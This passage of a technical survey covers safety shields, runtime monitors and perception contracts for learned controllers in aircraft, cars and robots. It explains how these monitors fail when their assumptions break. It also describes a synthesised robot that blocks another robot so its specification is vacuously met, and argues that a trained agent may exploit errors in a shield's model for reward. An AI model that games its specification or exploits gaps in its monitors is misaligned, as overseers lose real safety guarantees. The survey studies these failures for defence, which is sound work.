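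These requirements depend on the true position, so engineers can check them on labelled images but not on a moving aircraft. The researchers therefore computed another assumption, about the estimates alone, which a runtime monitor can check, stopping the aircraft if an estimate violates it. The monitor needs only seven states with three distance ranges. With 101 ranges it needs 301 states, and the computation took 82 seconds.

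In this model, the aircraft starts from a known position and responds to each command in exactly one way. The monitor can therefore check readings without measuring the aircraft's position, because that position can be calculated from the commands so far. On a real taxiway, wind or a wet surface would gradually make the calculation wrong.

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on 11,108 images and used those rates in a probabilistic model. The aircraft never broke a safety rule in this model. But as runs got longer, the probability that the monitor would stop the aircraft approached 100 per cent, though more slowly with the more accurate of two networks. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe by stopping it, which is acceptable on a taxiway but would not be on a landing approach.

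### Confusion matrices as contracts

The error rates in that model form a confusion matrix, which lists how often the network gives each possible answer for each true state. This is more informative than a single accuracy figure. The network placed the aircraft correctly 96 per cent of the time when it was near the centre line and 60 per cent of the time when it was on the right. When the aircraft was well to the left, the network was correct only 32 per cent of the time and otherwise classified it as central. If 90 per cent of the test images showed a central aircraft and 5 per cent showed it on each side, the overall accuracy would be 91 per cent, even though the network misclassified most images of an aircraft on the left.

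A contract can set a separate minimum for each true state. Incer and colleagues did this for the pedestrian detector in the last section. If *r* is the rate at which the detector recognises pedestrians, the car behaves safely with probability at least 1.58*r* − 0.622. They required this probability to be at least 0.99(1 − 0.1*d*) at distance *d*. Solving for *r* gives

*r* ≥ 1.02 − 0.063*d*,

which gives the minimum rates quoted there. The rate must also never fall below 60 per cent, because the controller's own contract assumes at least that. For objects other than pedestrians, a recognition rate of 30 per cent is enough, since mistaking them hardly affects safety.

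The model that links the recognition rate to safety samples the network's output anew at each step, based only on the true state at that step. The TaxiNet model does the same.

### Errors that last

Suppose a car takes ten pictures per second, and its detector recognises pedestrians in 99 per cent of pictures. The car hits a pedestrian only if the detector misses them in ten pictures in a row.

If the errors are independent, the probability of ten successive misses is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. But suppose the detector works perfectly on 99 per cent of approaches, and on the other 1 per cent low sun makes it miss the pedestrian in every picture. It still recognises pedestrians in 99 per cent of pictures, so its confusion matrix is the same, but the car now hits the pedestrian on one approach in a hundred.

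The second case is closer to how cameras fail. In the auto-landing study, the glare that hid the runway depended on the sun's position, which does not change from frame to frame. If engineers shuffle the test pictures together, adding more will not help them tell the two cases apart, because the cases differ in which pictures came from the same landing approach.

One remedy is to include the lighting in the model's state and measure a confusion matrix for each kind of light. Another is to avoid probabilities, as perception contracts do, and prove that the system stays safe even with the worst allowed error at every step. That proof holds even if errors cluster, as long as they stay within the contract. But if 7.6 per cent of estimates fall outside the contract, those estimates may also cluster.

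### Shields that do not know the true state

A shield can also account directly for uncertainty about the state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues use a partially observable MDP, in which an observation may fit several states. Their shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in. After each action, it lists all the possible next states and removes those that could not have produced the latest observation.

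The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whichever state on the list it is in. This is stricter than requiring each state to be safe on its own. Suppose a drone could be in one of two cells. In one, only flying north avoids a crash, and in the other, only flying south does. A drone that knows its cell can stay safe, but no direction is safe in both cells, so the shield has to prevent the drone from ever becoming unsure which of the two it is in.

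Like the water tank's shield, this one tolerates no risk, so its model needs only the possible transitions and observations, not their probabilities. If the requirement is just to avoid bad states, the model may again include transitions that never happen in reality. The theorem and its definition require every real transition to be in the model, but the paper's explanation of the theorem reverses this and requires every transition in the model to exist in reality. An engineer who followed the explanation could leave a dangerous transition out of the model.

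In six small grid worlds, agents without a shield broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents never did. When the researchers removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, agents went on to commit 1,867 violations during training if the removal was sudden and 27 if it was gradual. This suggests that phasing out a shield reduces an agent's dependence on it, although doing so does not preserve the safety guarantee.

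The theorems of Carr and colleagues allow for some errors in the list of transitions but assume that the sensor model is correct, which is hard to ensure for a neural network. If the network could conceivably give any answer in any state, no observation rules out any state, and the shield has to act as if it had no observations. If engineers instead leave out every error that did not occur in testing, a rare error can remove the true state from the shield's list of possible states, and the guarantee fails. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, find that this kind of shield may be too conservative to be usable.

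The network can instead return a set of possible states. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that adjusts the size of the set on labelled data so that the set contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. The intended assurance is local, meaning that the action chosen at each step very likely leaves the system in a state from which it could stay safe if perception were perfect from then on.

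Conformal prediction assumes that future images resemble the labelled ones, including in how often each situation occurs. A shield may break this assumption because it changes where the aircraft goes. Scarbro and Mangal avoid the problem by estimating error rates separately for each true state, since the rate at which the network misjudges an aircraft on the left does not depend on how often the aircraft goes there. They put a confidence interval around each rate. Their shield then allows an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be acceptable under every probability distribution over states that fits the history and the intervals.

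With high probability over the choice of labelled data, the true rates lie inside the intervals and the shield's bound holds over a fixed number of steps. In four case studies, including TaxiNet, the shield and its variants improved safety compared with earlier methods. But the version with the guarantee is too slow for the largest models, and a faster version based on sampling has no such guarantee. The intervals also reflect the conditions in which the data was collected, so a low sun that blinds the camera for a whole run would push the error rate far outside them.

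### Combining proofs with tests

Some parts of a system allow proofs and others only tests, so engineers need a way to combine the two. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that assigns each contract a lower bound on the probability that it holds, along with a confidence level. The bound can come from simulated tests, from a proof checked by the program Lean, or from an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

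If one contract holds with probability at least *p*₁ and another with probability at least *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1. Two bounds of 99 per cent therefore give a joint bound of 98 per cent. This bound holds even if the failures are related, because the worst case is that they never coincide. The tool also checks each contract over a whole simulated run, so an error that lasts the entire run counts as one failed run and cannot be hidden by averaging over frames.

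One case study is an emergency braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough, the laser is accurate when there is no rain or snow, and the learned camera has no guarantee. If two of the three readings are accurate, the median equals one of them or lies between them, so it is accurate too. This proves the perception contract for the 35 per cent of scenarios in which both the radar and the laser are reliable, without any assumption about the camera. The tool can then run all its tests on the other 65 per cent.

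After eight hours of simulation, this method showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of runs. Testing the whole system for the same time gave 91.55 per cent. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81 and 99.61 per cent. The proofs for the braking system took people considerable time, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so no one has to trust its author.

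These case studies contain less learned perception than their subject suggests. The braking system's camera is simulated as the true distance plus a little random noise, so its errors do not persist as a real network's might. The sensor specifications and the effect of the brakes are assumptions. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee covers the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

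In all these methods, the proofs cover the controller, the model of the vehicle and the logic that connects the contracts. Engineers either check by sampling that the network meets its contract or assume that it does, which limits how strong the final guarantee can be. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens in fewer than one run in a million, they need about 3 million independent runs without a failure. Each camera landing takes nearly four minutes, so these runs would take about 22 years of simulated flying. The result would still apply only to the runways and weather that the simulator can produce.

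## What happens when an assumption is false?

Every guarantee about a wrapped system, like a contract, has the form "if *A* holds, then *G* holds", where *A* covers the whole trusted base and *G* is the safety requirement. If *A* is false, the proof is still correct, but we can't conclude anything about the system from it.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If a 101st plane arrives, a controller that stops serving every plane still meets this specification. Nothing in the specification makes the algorithm that computes the controller choose a better one.

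### How bad can it get?

The proof puts no limit on the damage, but engineers can often calculate one. Suppose a wrapper assumes that a car can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 50 metres from a wall it allows a speed of 10 metres per second, from which the car can just stop. If the brakes deliver only 0.8, the car reaches the wall at

√(10² − 2 × 0.8 × 50) = √20 ≈ 4.5 metres per second.

More generally, a car that starts braking at the edge of its supposed safe set, at speed *v*, hits the wall at *v*√(1 − *b*′/*b*), where *b* is the assumed braking and *b*′ the real one. Because of the square root, small errors have a disproportionately large effect. Brakes that are 20 per cent too weak leave the car with 45 per cent of its speed, and those that are 1 per cent too weak leave it with 10 per cent. A car that starts braking earlier may still stop in time, and the weak brakes would be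 enough from 62.5 metres away.

The hot-water tank's shield allows the agent to open the valve at level 93 for the required three seconds, on the assumption that at most 2 litres per second flow in. If 3 litres per second flow in and none flow out, the level rises one litre further above the assumed maximum each second, reaching 96, 99 and then 102, which is 2 litres more than the tank holds.

The outcome depends on how the shield treats an observation that its model rules out. If it kept applying its rules, it would close the valve after three seconds and the tank would spill 2 litres. If it lifted all restrictions, as a shield with a paradise state does, the agent could leave the valve open and the tank would keep overflowing.

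### Five kinds of assumption

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) lists several ways a real system can depart from its model: parts fail, sensors give uncertain readings, disturbances affect the actuators, and engineers may have simplified the physics or expected too much of other agents. Zheng and colleagues also want contracts to record limits on delay. If we include the wrapper's own code, there are five kinds of assumption, about physical dynamics, other agents, sensors, timing and code.

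In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) describe a robot experiment that involves all five. They proved that a small wheeled robot never drives into an obstacle, then ran the resulting wrapper on a real robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second.

| Assumption about | What the proof assumes | What the researchers found or did |
|---|---|---|
| Physical dynamics | The robot stops instantly | It needs about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed |
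| Other agents | The distance to an obstacle shrinks only because the robot moves | They also tested obstacles that moved |
| Sensors | Distance readings are exact | Readings were off by up to 3 cm, and the sensor detected about 94% of obstacles |
| Timing | The wrapper makes a decision at least every 220 milliseconds | Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds |
| Code | The untrusted controller cannot write to the wrapper's memory | They left the proof of this to other work |

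The researchers subtracted the stopping distance from each reading, so that the robot behaved almost as if it could stop instantly. They also left a margin of about 3 centimetres for errors in sensing and movement. With these allowances, the wrapper worked well on the real robot. When a faulty controller sped up near an obstacle, the wrapper stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres short of it.

The timing assumption leaves no margin for a late decision. The wrapper lets the robot drive on only if the obstacle is at least 5.5 centimetres away, which is the furthest the robot can travel before the next decision (0.22 seconds at 25 centimetres per second). If one cycle took 0.3 seconds, the robot could travel 7.5 centimetres and hit the obstacle.

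In simulation, small sensor disturbances did no harm, and the wrapper detected both large disturbances and a malicious obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues write that the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but in the caption to their graph they describe these runs as collisions caused by the environment. Collisions seem plausible, at least with the malicious obstacle, since a stopped robot can't prevent something else from hitting it.

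### Sharing the road with other drivers

A car faces the same problem on every trip. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, describe a car with other vehicles on all sides. Nothing the car does can guarantee that the others won't hit it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay in the parking lot. The paper therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, rather than one that is never in an accident.

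Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses the legal duty of care in mathematics. A driver must take reasonable care but may make reasonable assumptions about what others will do. RSS formalises five common-sense principles: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

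For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*₀² / 2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₀ that of the front car. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to *a*, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *B* at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

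When the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. After stopping, it must not set off until the gap is safe. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction, as in a Simplex design. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the prescribed braking prevents a collision until the car is back in a safe situation.

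Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the front car actually brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25. A rear car that does no more than the rules require hits it at √(2 × 4 × 5), or about 6.3 metres per second.

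Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer holds in this case. The rear car cannot know how good the front car's brakes are. One could assume the worst and make *B* infinite, which removes the last term and treats every car ahead as already stopped. In the example, the gap would grow to 65 metres. They argue that traffic could not flow normally at such distances, so regulators should set reasonable values, which may differ between human and robot drivers and between dry and icy roads.

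The rules also contain some hidden slack. An introduction to them, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), describes *b* as the rear car's hardest comfortable braking. Most cars can brake harder than that in an emergency. In the example, braking at 4.4 instead of 4 would be enough to avoid the crash.

A guarantee about blame is weaker than one about harm, because a passenger is injured just as badly when the other driver is at fault. The fifth rule partly addresses this by requiring the car to avoid accidents that others would cause, if it can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that there would be no accidents if all road users followed the rules and the assumptions held. But a self-driving car will share the road with people who break the rules, for example by tailgating.

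Another objection is that the rules assume correct perception. The paper's reply is redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect each object. Its target is at most one fatality in a billion hours, which it estimates would require testing the sensors on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data. This estimate relies on the subsystems failing independently, in which case two that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If fog or low sun blinds both, their failure rates can no longer be multiplied, and the reply is much weaker.

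The rules avoid the conflicting demands that separate shields may make. They set an upper limit on a car's acceleration for each car nearby, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies all of them. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies formal models of the rules, including one for cars that meet head-on in the same lane, where both drivers share responsibility for braking.

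### Controllers that break their own assumptions

A controller can also cause the environment to break the assumption. Bloem and colleagues compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

In one example, a system receives requests and must grant each one at the next step. It may assume that requests keep coming forever, and that nobody repeats a request before the system has granted it. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it too early or stop making requests, and either one breaks an assumption.

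Real tools find such solutions. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot in a maze of six cells, arranged in two rows of three. The robot must keep visiting two opposite corners, passing through the middle column each time. The specification assumes that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, so the second robot can't block the middle forever.

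The synthesis tool slugs computed a strategy in which the first robot waits for the second to move to the upper row, drives into one of the corners that the second has to visit, and stays there for good. The second robot can then no longer complete its rounds, which makes the assumption false. The specification is therefore satisfied, even though the first robot has stopped doing its job. Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

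The danger depends on whether the controller's own actions can make an assumption false. The tank's shield can open the valve, but it can't break the assumption about flow rate because the pipe limits how fast the water flows. A delivery robot can break an assumption by blocking a corridor, and a car whose camera is reliable only at low speed can make the camera unreliable by driving too fast.

There are several remedies, none of them complete:

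- The usual algorithms for GR(1), the class of temporal requirements that Pacti also handles, make the system keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. In the example with requests, the system would then lose as soon as it missed a grant. But if it only has to grant each request eventually, no single step breaks the guarantee, and the loophole is back.
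- Designers can accept only assumptions that the environment is able to fulfil whatever the controller does. They can test this by swapping the two players in the game and checking whether the environment has a winning strategy. Bloem and colleagues consider this condition rather strong. It would exclude the maze, where a parked robot can always get in the way. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) likewise defines environment assumptions so that an agent cannot win by making them false.
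- Majumdar and colleagues require that at every point in a run, the environment can still go on to fulfil its liveness assumptions. In the maze, their algorithm makes the first robot wait until the other has reached its corner, then drive past. The computing time grows with the square of the number of positions, as it does for ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

Watching a single run cannot show whether the condition of Majumdar and colleagues holds, because the condition depends on what else the environment could have done. Designers therefore have to build it in when they compute the controller.

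### Can a learner be drawn to the model's errors?

The synthesis tool exploited a gap in its specification because nothing in the specification penalized this. A reinforcement learner might exploit errors in a wrapper's model for a similar reason. The wrapper blocks every dangerous action that its model correctly identifies, so the only ones that get through are those the model is wrong about. If some of these earn high reward, training will reinforce them.

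This can happen even if the learner never detects the error. If a car earns more reward for arriving sooner, the fastest policy that the wrapper allows drives at the edge of the supposed safe set, where a 20 per cent error about the brakes leads to a crash. A cautious driver with the same brakes might never notice the error. The simulated F-16s that came within half a foot of their minimum separation show how completely a controller can use up the margin a wrapper leaves it, although that controller followed fixed rules and had not been trained.

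A false assumption could be more dangerous if the agent was rewarded in training for unsafe actions that the shield replaced. If the shield's model is wrong in some state, the shield may let through a dangerous action that the agent has never learned to avoid. Alshiekh and colleagues see no problem in rewarding unsafe proposals, because they assume that the shield always corrects them.

However, an agent that trains in the real world and loses reward when it crashes will learn to avoid the wrapper's errors that often cause crashes. It has to crash to learn this, so it may never learn it for rare events. An agent trained in a simulator that shares the wrapper's error learns nothing about that error.

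Testing the model on an earlier policy doesn't show that it is accurate for a new one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one driving policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. A new policy might have a one in 100 million chance of performing an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to an accident. The simulator may not model that reaction, because the old policy never provoked it.

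There is little direct evidence for this argument. Most of the shielding experiments described in earlier sections gave the shield an accurate model, so they can't show whether training leads agents towards errors. A simple test would be to put a known error into a shield's model and compare how often a trained agent and a random one reach the states the error affects. Without such results, it seems prudent to expect a capable learner to find errors that raise its reward.

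### Safety margins and graceful failure

The obvious precaution is to assume less. Hobbs and colleagues suggest replacing a single predicted behaviour with a range wide enough to cover the difference between model and reality. A wrapper that assumes braking of only 0.8 metres per second squared permits a speed of 8.9 metres per second at 50 metres from the wall, instead of 10. A tank shield that allows for an inflow of 3 litres per second lets the agent open the valve only at level 90 or below.

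The margin restricts the system all the time, even when the original assumption holds, and it only replaces that assumption with a weaker one. Engineers can't remove every assumption this way because, as Bloem and colleagues note, designers typically add an assumption only when they need it. If engineers remove too many, the safe set becomes empty.

Bloem and colleagues therefore also want systems to do as well as they can after an assumption fails. Suppose a system must answer two kinds of request, but never both at once, and assumes that they never arrive together. If they arrive together even once, the system can ignore every request from then on and still meet the bare specification. A sensible system would drop one of the two requests and keep answering later ones.

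They review several methods for computing systems that behave more sensibly:

- Robust synthesis counts the steps at which the environment breaks its assumptions and those at which the system breaks its guarantees. It then looks for a system with the best worst-case ratio between the two, so that small faults have small effects.
- A *k*-resilient system keeps its guarantees in full through up to *k* violations, as long as it has enough time to recover before the next batch.
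- Recovery transitions add sensible responses to some violations after the system has been computed, without changing how it normally behaves.

Counting violations doesn't work for liveness properties, because no single step violates them. The robust methods are also designed for an adversarial environment, so the system may do less than it could when assumptions fail only by chance.

In the water tank example, the level rises from 93 to 96 in one second, which is impossible according to the model. A wrapper that detects this could respond gracefully by closing the valve immediately, or a second later at 99. This would break the rule against wearing out the valve, but the tank would not overflow. The wrapper can do this only if the engineer has ranked its rules beforehand.

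When an upstream component's assumption fails, the wrapper may not be able to detect the failure on its own. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception module report "unknown" or a degraded status when its conditions no longer hold, instead of passing on an estimate that looks normal.

### Checking that the world still fits the model

ModelPlex, Mitsch and Platzer's method, derives runtime checks of a safety proof's assumptions from the proof itself. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares it to Simplex but notes that ModelPlex's monitors have their own proof and check the environment as well as the controller.

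The robot from the table shows how this works. Let *d* be the distance to the obstacle, *v* the robot's speed, *V* its top speed and ε the longest time between decisions. The check on the controller accepts a new speed *v*⁺ if

*v*⁺ = 0, or *d* ≥ ε*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*.

If the untrusted controller's choice fails this check, the wrapper stops the robot. The check on the world comes after the robot has moved. If a time *t* has passed and the new distance is *d*⁺, it requires

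*t* ≤ ε and *d*⁺ ≥ *v*(ε − *t*).

The remaining distance must cover whatever the robot could still travel before its next decision is due. At 25 centimetres per second, with 0.02 seconds left, that is half a centimetre. Mitsch and Platzer prove that as long as every check succeeds, the safety theorem applies to the run so far.

The check that the world matches the model is deliberately loose. If it required the robot to be exactly where the equations predict, it would raise alarms constantly, because no sensor is that precise. But an obstacle could rush from 60 centimetres away to 10 without raising an alarm, since the robot would still have room to stop. That is enough for the safety proof, but an engineer would probably want to know that obstacles are moving even though the model treats them as stationary.

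When the check finds that the world doesn't match the model, the wrapper can raise an alarm and try its fallback, but safety is no longer guaranteed. Mitsch and Platzer can prove the fallback safe only if engineers know a limit on how far reality departs from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor can also miss departures between readings. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state.

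An alarm can also come too late to help. In the car that relies on braking at 1 metre per second squared, the weak brakes show up only when the car uses them. After one second of braking, a monitor could detect the problem because the car is going 9.2 metres per second instead of 9, but the wall is then 40.4 metres away and the car needs 52.9 metres to stop. A brief brake test further from the wall would have revealed the fault in time. Runtime checks therefore work best with margins, which leave time to act on them.

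### From the proof to machine code

The wrapper's code can also be wrong, for instance if a programmer copies the reversed inequality printed in Hobbs and colleagues' braking-car example. Even a correct formula can give a wrong result on a computer, because the proof uses real numbers and the processor rounds them to a limited number of digits.

VeriPhy, the system that Bohrer and colleagues used for their robot, closes most of this gap with a chain of proofs:

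1. The engineer proves the model safe in a theorem prover called KeYmaera X.
2. ModelPlex generates the checks and the fallback, along with a proof that the wrapped system is safe.
3. VeriPhy replaces each real number with a range of whole numbers that is certain to contain it. A comparison can now come out true, false or unknown, and the wrapper uses the fallback unless the check on the controller is definitely true.
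4. A compiler that is itself verified translates the program into machine code.

The result is a theorem about the code that runs on the robot, not just about its design. Its guarantee holds only if the sensor and motor drivers are correct and the untrusted controller cannot interfere with the wrapper's memory. For example, a driver that reported twice the true distance would invalidate the guarantee. The program may also run out of memory and stop. The guarantee also depends on the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in total), a small hand-written parser and the software that solves the arithmetic.

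Proofs of this kind used to take years of expert effort, which made them too expensive for most projects, but the cost is falling quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

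Nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so when the model makes a mistake, it only has to try again. If a language model can verify 123 general-purpose libraries, it should be able to verify a wrapper, which designers keep small on purpose. It will then be harder to cite cost as a reason for leaving a wrapper unverified.

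These proofs also have assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs cover specified entry points, inputs below 64 megabytes, and a model of the processor and operating system. For a car, proofs that take less effort can remove programming errors from the trusted base, but the braking figure still has to come from road measurements.

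## Can the wrapper's model be learned from data?

A shield has to block a dangerous action before the agent first tries it, but learning what an action does normally means trying it. Engineers can measure a car's brakes on a test track, where a late stop does no harm, but many other dangers are harder to measure safely.

### Harms that nobody has observed

Suppose a robot can press a green button or a red one. It has pressed green many times without harm and has never pressed red. In one possible world, the red button earns a large reward, and in another, it destroys the robot. The robot's data are the same in both worlds, so any learner that relies only on data, however clever its algorithm, must behave the same way in both until it first presses red. If it would ever press red in the first world, it risks destroying the robot in the second, but if it never presses red, it can't earn the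 reward.

Surviving a few presses doesn't settle the matter either, because a rare failure may not have shown up yet.

Learning a shield therefore requires some knowledge from outside the data, such as a formula for how the system moves. A shield computed from previously collected data may protect the system throughout its service, but the guarantee does not cover the data collection itself, which may have involved trying the dangerous actions.

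### Robust shielding

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect their data in a simulator. They sample every action in every state, estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, and compute a shield that allows for errors in the estimates.

Suppose a simulated drone flies north past a building 100 times. It crashes 10 times, ends up in a narrow gap 30 times and reaches open air 60 times. The safest route out of the gap has a 20 per cent risk of a crash, while open air has none. If these frequencies were the true probabilities, flying north would have a crash risk of 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 16 per cent.

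Robust shielding replaces each frequency with a Clopper-Pearson interval, a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the intervals are 5 to 18 per cent for a crash, 21 to 40 for the gap and 50 to 70 for open air. The algorithm then uses the probabilities within these intervals that add up to 100 per cent and give the highest risk. These are 18, 32 and 50 per cent, and the risk is 0.18 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 24.4 per cent. If the limit is 20 per cent, a shield that uses the frequencies directly allows the drone to fly north, but a robust shield does not.

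More data narrow the intervals. The table shows the interval for a crash if the drone keeps crashing in 10 per cent of attempts.

| Attempts | Crashes | 95% interval for the crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% |

After 1,000 attempts with the same frequencies, the worst-case risk of flying north falls to about 18 per cent, so the robust shield allows it.

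An MDP with a set of possible probabilities for each action is called a robust MDP. For each state *s*, the algorithm computes the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee:

β(*s*) = min over actions *a* of [max over allowed probabilities μ of Σ μ(*s*′) β(*s*′)],

with β = 1 in unsafe states. The shield itself works like the 2025 design in which the agent divides a risk allowance among the possible next states, except that the average allowance must now stay within the limit under the worst probabilities.

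Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound and optimal. Soundness means that every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk within the limit for all probabilities in the intervals. Optimality means that for every policy that keeps the risk within the limit in this way, some policy that obeys the shield earns the same reward, or almost the same if the designer only approximates β. The agent may still lose reward because the true probabilities are uncertain. For example, with 100 attempts and a 20 per cent limit, it could not fly north even if the true risk were 16 per cent.

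#### From confidence in the model to confidence in safety

The guarantee carries over to the sampled system if every interval contains the true probability. If there are ψ intervals and each is wrong with probability at most τ, they are all correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ. One test environment, a grid with 225 states and five actions, has 225 × 225 × 5 = 253,125 intervals if nobody knows which moves are possible. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each interval can have only about a 1 in 5 million chance of being wrong, which makes the intervals wider. If an outcome never occurs in 1,000 attempts, the upper limit on its probability is 0.4 per cent for a single interval at 95 per cent confidence, but 1.6 per cent at the stricter level.

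The result is a statement such as "with 95 per cent confidence, the risk is at most 1 per cent". The 95 per cent refers to the data collection and the 1 per cent to the runs afterwards. If the data happen to be misleading, the guarantee may fail for every later run, not just for one in 20.

The upper limit on the probability of an outcome that never occurred gets smaller with more data but never reaches zero. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. After 1,000 attempts, the lower limits for the drone's three outcomes add up to 92 per cent, so the designer can rule out a fourth outcome only by assuming that every possible outcome has a probability of at least 8 per cent. That assumption is least plausible for rare catastrophic failures, which are often the main reason for having a shield.

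#### What the experiments show

The researchers tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and *Pac-Man*, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the safety limit wherever they could be built. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples left the intervals too wide for any shield to meet the limit. Rewards with robust shields were low when there was little data, and approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the samples grew. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned high rewards, but frequently broke the safety limit with small and medium samples.

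The researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes in each of three training runs. Even if 15 episodes pass without a violation, the risk of one could still be 18 per cent, and the limit for one task was 1 per cent. The case for the robust shields therefore rests mainly on the proof.

The method doesn't make data collection safe. In the grid, collecting 1,000 samples per action in each state would take over 1.1 million trials, many of them next to a bomb. These trials can be run safely in a simulator, but the guarantee then covers only the simulator.

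### Learning the shield while the agent acts

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that needs neither a simulator nor a model. It builds an automaton from the agent's experience and regularly recomputes the shield from it. The algorithm merges histories that seem to lead to the same behaviour, so the shield can block an action that the agent has never tried in exactly the current situation.

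The standard version of this algorithm merges two histories unless an observation contradicts the merger. With little data, it often labels safe actions as dangerous and stops the agent from exploring. Waga and colleagues merge histories only when a long stretch of matching experience supports the merger, and their shield allows any action the automaton has no information about. The shield would therefore let the robot press the red button once. The designer has to supply the safety rule and a finite list of actions and observations. The paper reports significantly fewer undesired events during training but doesn't prove that the agent avoids them.

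#### Recovery policies

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies together. The task policy learns to earn reward, and the backup policy learns only to avoid violations. A safety critic estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy. If the estimate is below the limit for the current step, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. This resembles a Simplex design in which training also produces the baseline controller and the test for switching to it.

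The limits for the individual steps add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. According to the paper's first theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the critic is correct and the backup policy's risk from the start is below ε. This is not quite right as stated, because the backup policy's risk can add to the risk the step limits allow. Suppose ε is 10 per cent and each of ten steps has a limit of 1 per cent. At the first step every action is risky, so the backup policy takes over and crashes with probability 9 per cent. If the agent survives, it reaches a state where it could avoid all further risk, but the task policy takes nine actions with a risk of just under 1 per cent each, which brings the total risk to nearly 17 per cent.

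The total probability of a violation is always below 2ε. Violations in which the backup policy has been in control from the start have a probability below ε. Every other violation follows a last permitted action by the task policy, and the limits on those actions add up to at most ε. A designer can therefore repair the guarantee by reserving part of the budget for the backup policy.

The critic's accuracy depends on what the designer knows. If the transition probabilities are known, the critic can be exact from the first step. Otherwise the agent can estimate the probabilities by counting outcomes. The paper's guarantee then requires it to have tried every action in every state on the order of

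(*H*/ε′)² · |*S*| · log(|*A*||*S*|/δ)

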